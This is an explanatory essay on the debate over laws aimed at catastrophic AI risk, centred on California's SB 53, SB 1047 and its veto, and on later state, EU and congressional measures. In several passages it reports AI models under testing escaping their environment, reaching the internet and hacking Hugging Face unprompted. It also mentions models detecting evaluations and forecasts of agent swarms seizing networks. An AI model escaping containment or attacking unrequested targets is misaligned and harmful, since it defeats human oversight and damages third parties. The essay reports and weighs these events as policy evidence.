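# Regulating Speculative AI Risks: The Case For and Against Laws Aimed at Catastrophe

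## The dispute in outline

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with existing harms, such as faked intimate images or biased hiring software. A smaller group deals with disasters that have not happened, such as someone using an AI model to make a biological weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control and doing enormous damage by itself. Supporters of these laws think that waiting for proof could mean waiting for the disaster. Opponents think that legislators are regulating science fiction and hurting real companies and people in the process. The best-known American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year and enacted almost 150, as Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy*, and the press calls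 all of it "AI legislation".

People already disagree about SB 53's rule on reporting incidents. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer's loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The hack injured nobody. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrowness a mistake. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's wider bill, SB 1047, in 2024.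 OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but a month after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Views of that duty depend on what the break-in is taken to be evidence of. If it was a low-harm preview of something much worse, a regulator should want to hear of it early, and an injury threshold would exclude it from reporting. If it was a security failure at one company, ordinary law can deal with it, and a special duty to report harmless misbehaviour adds paperwork on the basis of a prediction. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) describes one ordinary legal response, the lawsuit that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed that November. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and catastrophe laws concern harms that people want to prevent rather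 than litigate afterwards. The drafting of the reporting duty therefore raises the general question of whether binding law should target AI harms that have not yet occurred at scale.

### Terms, and what "speculative" can mean

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a test that is easier to check than "most capable", so they have often used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. According to PolicyRisk's bill summary, SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model), and applies its heavier duties to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to reach 10^26. The threshold is only a proxy for danger, but the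 blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who broadly backed SB 1047, defended the same one in May 2024 as the best approximation available. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he relied on estimates that no model then on the market had reached it.

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm from AI. SB 53 defines such harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the harm must also result from help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control. *Loss of control* is when an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user and nobody can readily stop or correct it. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify,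 so its developer cannot recall it.

The statutory threshold of $1 billion in damage is far below human extinction, and a single bad hurricane causes many times that much. Someone can therefore find talk of extinction absurd and still accept that an AI-assisted cyberattack might legally qualify as a catastrophe. Supporters sometimes forget that good evidence of a coming billion-dollar cyberattack is not yet evidence that everyone will die.

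Critics who call these harms speculative can mean three things. The first is that nobody has ever observed the harm. Extinction is the obvious example, and waiting will never produce a past case to study. The second is that nobody can measure the probability. Without previous cases to count, a figure such as 10% is a person's judgement, so a cost-benefit analysis has no firm probability to use. The third, weaker meaning is that the harm has occurred but has not yet been large. Since the Hugging Face hack, loss of control is speculative mainly in this third sense.

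The complaints need different answers. Laboratory tests and theoretical argument can provide evidence about a harm that nobody has observed, but neither can show how often it would occur. For a harm that has so far stayed small, the dispute is about whether the damage will grow as models become more capable or whether defences will keep pace. Some claims also move from one class to another over time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic is discussed below, said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models recognising when they are being tested used to be science fiction and now comes up daily in the work. This observation is about behaviour and does not establish how much damage such a model would do.

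### The charge and the reply

The case against catastrophe laws usually arrives as one bundle, but it contains four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The premise is unproven. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and forecasts that one will do so rest on theory or on the intuitions of insiders.
2. The laws cost innovation and open models. They slow developers down, and duties that suit a company running its model on its own servers may be impossible for one that publishes the weights.
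3. They crowd out present harms. Legislators have limited time and attention, and hours spent on hypothetical bioweapons are hours not spent on fraud, discrimination or surveillance.
4. They serve the interests of those who promote them, by burdening smaller rivals or by making the product sound immensely powerful.

None of these claims entails the others, and two of them are in tension with each other and with a common defence of the laws. A rule that costs almost nothing to follow does little to keep out competitors, so a critic who says that a law is empty cannot easily add that large firms want it as protection from competition. Mowshowitz conceded that SB 1047 might help entrench the leading labs to some degree, but expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what they spend on computing. An economist could test that prediction and show it to be wrong. The claim about the premise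 cannot settle the dispute alone, because how much proof a law needs depends on how much of a burden it imposes.

Supporters need not think catastrophe likely. They argue that some of these harms cannot be undone, so the usual method of legislating after the first few accidents fails for them. The developers, who know most about the models, report behaviour that they did not intend and cannot reliably prevent. Supporters also argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and that law is the usual way to bind them all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, all of which rules can affect. Supporters also say that the first rules require little of developers. An analysis by the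 California State Assembly found that SB 53 makes developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but prescribes no particular standard.

The argument is most open to challenge at its last step, because it is unclear how much a law that requires only explanations does to prevent catastrophe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) raises this objection from the supporters' side. It argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including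 on loss of control. Light duties are easy to justify on thin evidence but may achieve little, and the stronger duties that might work need a stronger case.

### Who holds which view

The sides do not follow party lines. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not materialise, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the extinction warnings as a "doom loop" (The Next Web, *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). Free-market policy analysts led the opposition to SB 1047 two years earlier, including Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. Technology companies also lobbied against the bills, though OpenAI had changed course by September 2026 and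 was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

Critics on the left often want more regulation but distrust the reasons AI insiders give for it. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but calls them ideologues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He worries less about superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) than about companies degrading everything else in the rush to build it. He wants government to constrain the industry but trusts neither the industry nor the Trump administration to write the rules. Someone can therefore reject the catastrophic premise and still want binding law.

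The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal have warned of catastrophic risk for years. Scholars from Stanford and Berkeley helped lead the 2025 expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union, the advocacy group Tech Oversight California and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, among the backers of SB 53. Amodei is the most prominent company head among the supporters.

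Opponents often call people in this camp "doomers". The word is mostly pejorative, and it doesn't distinguish people who expect extinction from people who want AI incidents reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei mentions that his company has been accused of "doomerism", hype and regulatory capture (the shaping of rules by the firms they govern). Coxon, who thinks AI could kill everyone, told Axios that the word doom was "kind of silly".

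### From the 2023 statement to December 2026

The current dispute took shape in 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024; Newsom vetoed it that September and signed SB 53 a year later. In June 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow government power to block the deployment of unsafe models, in an interview reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026). The Hugging Face hack came in July. Late that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government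 to help build the means to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). The federal government began voluntary security reviews of advanced models in August, and the warnings described below followed in September. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported that by early October Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena and companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from the White House. Bonta sued in November. On November 25 *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reported that top Democrats were demanding new restrictions after learning of safety alarms inside the labs. At the start of December, SB 53 was in force and the question of wider rules was unresolved.

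### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Gambling with our lives*), and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million views within a day or so.

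Colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the probability that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员警告"AI灭绝人类"后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions.) Two days before the resignation, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted a more guarded statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023.

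Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Although he kept equity in OpenAI, this makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a sales pitch, which is what sceptics have long suspected talk of danger to be. But sincere people can still be wrong. Karpf objects that the safety researchers belong to one close community and have talked one another into the same conclusions. If he is right, legislators should give twenty insiders who agree less weight than twenty independent witnesses. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight. His account is useful evidence about incentives and about how models behave in the lab, but his date for extinction and Hubinger's percentage are forecasts.

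Amodei responded on September 12 with an essay calling on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He granted that the damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although his warning is specific about timing, it extrapolates from a small harm to a large one and assumes that alignment and defences will not improve as quickly as capability.

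Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two would now allow real progress in alignment. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access at every frontier company, common standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with him.

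In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argued that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill, and who may hope to work for it one day, are a weaker check. This is a good point, and it supports binding law. Amodei's essay had already called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he outlined legislation that would include evaluators, mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement.

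Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their proposals had little in common. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill for a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill that, according to Common Dreams, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until Congress set up a regulatory structure. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted a select committee. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas brought up legislation on catastrophic risks during a television appearance. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, Lieu's partner on the kill-switch bill, asked for prudence and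 said that AI needed to flourish.

Some Democrats also doubted the alarm. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who bring extreme predictions to Congress usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported the select committee, partly because it would spare other staff from having to learn about AI. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend part of that time on a bill on data centres.

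## California's SB 1047: the text and what critics said of it

Critics first made the "science fiction" charge against a full legal text in 2024, while Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* argued that lawmakers had been swayed by one-sided accounts from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. Wiener complained that opponents kept dismissing the bill's supporters as "doomers" thinking of Terminator. Much of this dispute did not closely address the bill's text, which also changed repeatedly over the summer. The bill is best judged by its enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final wording that both houses passed and sent to the governor. The Assembly approved it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's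 Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Wiener's office, and the Senate then agreed 29 to 9, according to the office's follow-up release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million on them. At first the bill would have applied only to future models, as Lovely pointed out in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). Starting by 2027, a state agency was to reset the compute figures every year. It could not lower the dollar figures, which rose with inflation, and this limit matters for the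 governor's veto.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent what it called *critical harm*. The term covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied when a model acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The definition also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill never defined "mass casualties", but SB 53 later specified a number.

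Damage did not count as a critical harm if it resulted from information that a model gave out but an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion is a version of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, and it addresses the familiar objection that dangerous information is already on the internet. It also helps with a hypothetical from Dean Ball that Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* reprinted against an early version of the bill. In Ball's example, a skilled hacker with poor English breaks into a water treatment plant using their own malicious code and a professional-sounding email written by a chatbot. Under the enrolled text, the email would probably not amount to "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, and the developer would have had a good defence.

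The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" appear nowhere in the bill. The parts closest to science fiction are the clause on crimes by a barely supervised model and a requirement that developers consider whether a model could help create another dangerous model. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener wrote that "Terminator" risks were not the bill's focus and named new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid or the banks instead. That fairly describes most of the definition. But the critics also had a point, because the legislature itself found only that future AI "may" have the potential to create such threats. In 2024 nobody could point to a case of a model committing a serious crime unprompted, though the Hugging Face hack two years later was a small one.

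### What developers would have had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The legislature left the choice of tests and safeguards to the company.

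Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

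This prohibition was the bill's strongest provision, but some supporters did not mention it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that the bill "does remarkably little". He listed its main provisions as a safety plan, whistleblower protection and a clearer right to sue, leaving out the prohibition and the annual audits. Bengio, Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were more exact in their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They noted that the bill had no licensing regime, did not make companies ask a government agency for permission, and did not hold them strictly liable (liable even without fault), all of which the enrolled text supports.

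From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Examples included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or its weights escaping. If the bill had been in force in July 2026, and OpenAI's models had been large enough to be covered, the Hugging Face hack would have been a much stronger candidate for reporting than it was under SB 53, though OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether it "demonstrably" increased the risk.

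Under the whistleblower section, a developer could not stop employees from going to the attorney general or the labour commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. The section also protected employees who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection.

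The attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, when a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the final version let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. However, the bill's text requires harm or an imminent threat for these penalties but not for injunctions, so a court might have allowed the state to step in earlier.

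### What the amendments of summer 2024 removed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22. Several of the best-known criticisms quote wording that had gone by the end. The main changes, going by Brookings, the enrolled text and Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), were these:

| Point | Earlier versions | Enrolled text |
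|---|---|---|
| Test for covered models | Compute alone | Compute, plus a cost above $100 million |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risk |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties |
| Oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
| Enforcement before any harm | Lawsuits over negligent safety practices | Large penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |

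The legislature also added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, which Wiener presented as a response to open-source developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). Brookings points out that under the May 16 version, another company could have altered a model indefinitely while the original developer stayed liable. Critics were right to attack this defect.

The change to enforcement mattered most. Anthropic had asked for it, and acknowledged in its August letter that the amendments had "substantially narrowed" enforcement before harm (Anthropic, 2024). According to VentureBeat, the company now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Brookings judged that the same change greatly reduced the bill's power to protect people. Both assessments can be right. The usual argument for catastrophe laws is that lawsuits come too late, and the amendments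 made SB 1047 rely somewhat more on lawsuits after harm.

### Objections to the wording

Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher and former computer science professor, said that it "almost seems like science fiction" to see an actual bill like SB 1047. Reason joined that remark to a demand for a narrower bill about "specific near-term harms", but in the fuller quotations collected in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, the demand comes from Ethan Fast of the company VCreate. Stanley was objecting to a clause in the bill as it then stood, which placed duties on developers "before initiating training". He thought this was naive about what anyone can do before a model exists, and he worried that researchers would be afraid to try out ideas. His objections don't imply that AI catastrophes are fictional.

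His objection was valid against the early text. Chamber of Progress quotes a provision requiring a developer to affirm that its model "does not have a hazardous capability" and would not come close to having one, and complains that companies would have had to do so before they began testing. The enrolled text has no such affirmation and requires the model to be assessed after training and before use. But the protocol still had to describe, in advance, protections that would amount to reasonable care for a model whose abilities nobody had yet measured. Stanley also asked legislators not to "criminalize the researcher", and the penalties in the final text are all civil.

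Opponents emphasized the bill's criminal penalty before it was removed. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill did mention perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But as Brookings explains, a perjury conviction requires knowingly stating something false, so a wrong prediction about a model would not have been enough.

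Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the most influential complaints about what the bill would do. Li (2024), in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, argued that it would punish "budding coders and entrepreneurs" who could not predict every use of their models, cripple academic research, and devastate open-source development with a "kill switch". Her claim about beginners conflicts with the bill's definitions, because a student or small start-up does not spend $100 million on one training run. She conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, arguing only that better-funded universities might one day cross it. Her objection to the kill switch was stronger, because the June wording was ambiguous about models outside the developer's control. The legislature fixed that wording after her essay appeared.

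The bill also did not require developers to predict every use. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*: the duties concerned a short list of severe harms and required reasonable safeguards rather than complete protection. A group of Caltech researchers had made a similar mistake in claiming that developers had to rule out every harmful use. Brookings found that the version they criticised said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Li was right, however, that the bill did not address bias or deepfakes.

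Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied to Li that the bill was a light first step that relied on companies' own assessments, and that it turned promises many of them had already made into legal duties. Both essays had ties to interested parties. Lovely noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which led the opposition, had backed Li's start-up and that her essay did not mention it. Wiener's office had helped to arrange Bengio's essay. Regardless of these ties, Bengio was right about who would have been covered under the bill's definitions.

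### Objections to the approach and the premise

The amendments did little to satisfy people who objected to the whole idea. In late August, a coalition of opponents acknowledged that the sponsors had adopted several changes in good faith. But the coalition wrote in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) that no such change could help, because the bill still regulated the development of models.

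Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, gave the clearest version of this view in TIME. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng argued that legislators should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. He granted that adding dollar thresholds and removing criminal perjury penalties had made the bill "less bad". His objection describes SB 1047 accurately, since the bill's duties applied to a model because of its size, whatever people used it for. But he was wrong to imply that the bill demanded a guarantee against misuse, because no version did.

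The motor analogy is weakest for the harms that SB 1047 listed, assuming that models really can help to cause them. Ng's approach works well when there is an identifiable business to regulate, such as a hospital using AI for diagnosis. But a person trying to make a pathogen with a general-purpose chatbot would not register that use as a high-risk application, so the developer may be the only party who can test for the dangerous ability and block it. Motor makers have no comparable way to stop their product from working in a bomb. Ng differed from the bill's supporters in doubting that models can help to cause these harms, which he called "hypothetical". In a remark about the 2023 statement rather than this bill, he also described extinction by AI as a "dystopian science-fiction scenario" with little basis in reality.

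Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told policymakers not to listen to "fringe AI doomers". In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign, and Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun replied that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he attributed to inexperience and wild overestimates of their employers' lead. He was objecting only to the bill's premise, so his argument would apply equally to a perfectly drafted bill, and no clause could confirm or refute it. He also predicted that start-ups would die without open models. The bill did not ban publishing weights, although a company releasing them would have had to consider what others might turn the model into.

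Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made both kinds of objection in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical risks, that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". She supported its whistleblower section and its plan for a public computing cluster. In a later letter to the Assembly speaker, which the committee's Democrats also published, she and other members of California's House delegation repeated the complaint and added that experts disagreed even about the definitions and scope of AI safety.

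Lofgren wrote, as one of her objections, that firms would have to "adhere" to guidance that did not yet exist, but the enrolled bill required developers only to "consider" guidance and industry best practice. Wiener answered that the federal standards institute had already issued a detailed draft, and that a legislature that waits for perfectly clear standards will never pass anything. The bill's schedule gives Lofgren some support, because annual audits were to begin in January 2026 while the state had until January 2027 to issue the rules for conducting them. Auditors could have spent the first year checking companies for "reasonable care" without official guidance on how to do it.

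As evidence of the danger, Wiener cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical and biological weapons as a potential threat from their own models. This evidence showed that informed people were worried, but it didn't measure how much a model had helped anybody build a weapon, which was closer to what Lofgren was asking for. Wiener responded to her list of present harms by saying that the legislature considers bills one at a time and that about 30 other AI bills were still pending that session, several of them about deepfakes and discrimination.

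Bengio and colleagues answered the "science fiction" charge differently, arguing that if the risks are fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Aaronson made the same point to his readers, saying that someone who finds serious harm from current AI ridiculous has no reason to fear a law that applies only when serious harm occurs. This argument is persuasive about liability, but much less so about audits, protocols and annual statements, which companies must pay for whether or not anything goes wrong. Neil, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, raised this cost. He also argued that because a court would compare each developer's precautions with its competitors', the safest legal course would be to copy everyone else's plan, and then all the plans might fail in the same way. The enrolled text does make that comparison relevant, though not conclusive.

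### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was working in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

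The text supports the complaint about small models. The state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill would never have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train. This is an argument for covering more models, though, which fits poorly with the same message's warning against curtailing innovation. The complaint about basic functions is weaker. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley similarly called such safeguards overkill for an AI designed to write poetry. But the duties applied to the model as a whole, so a developer that had tested its general-purpose model for help with weapons had no extra duties when someone asked it for a poem.

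The governor agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and he did not adopt the "science fiction" charge. He called for safety protocols, proactive guardrails and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He said he disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve, or no role for the state. He allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, but said it had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He did not indicate how much evidence would be enough.

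Lofgren praised Newsom's veto and repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill*, 2024). Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on new guardrails, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, would lead the group.

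The enrolled text of SB 1047 is enough to settle most disputes about what duties the bill would have imposed and to whom they were owed. It doesn't show whether a model trained with 10^26 operations would help a novice make a pathogen, or whether one would ever commit a crime that nobody asked for. The legislature asserted that such things were possible and left developers to investigate them. The bill would have required developers to test each covered model before use and keep records that would let a third party replicate the tests, with an outside auditor checking compliance every year. Lofgren and Newsom both wanted better evidence before the state acted, but the veto also stopped a bill that would have required companies to collect some of it.

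## The laws now in force and the bills before Congress

State legislators returned to catastrophic risk soon after Newsom's veto. This time they mostly asked companies to disclose how they were addressing the risk, and left each company to decide whether to release a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 and concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. All nine call for a developer to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess what its models could do, and take measures against the risks it finds.

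### What California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers above its revenue threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. A smaller company that passes only the compute threshold has to provide only a high-level transparency report, according to the California State Assembly. It must also report incidents. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Newsom said that the bill "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him in arguing against using it as a national standard.

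In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. A year after Newsom faulted SB 1047 for leaving out such models, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. An early version required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped that requirement here too because of fierce opposition. The signed law resembles SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher fines for repeat violations, and it requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. According to CSIS, it has no whistleblower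 protection.

Illinois's SB 315 would require large developers to hire independent auditors, which neither California nor New York does. The legislature passed it in spring 2026, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in June. In July, the sponsors of a federal bill listed it with the California and New York laws as a state "statute", but that does not prove the governor had signed it.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American frontier laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. The code covers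 weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as large-scale manipulation, which no American frontier law counts as a catastrophe.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and call on a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $5 billion could be fined up to $150 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

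### What members of Congress have proposed

The most developed federal text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. Besides frontier AI, it covers fraud, job training and layoffs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that most of the frontier provisions resemble those in the state laws, but that the draft gives auditors a much larger role. Large developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation, within a year and again every six months.

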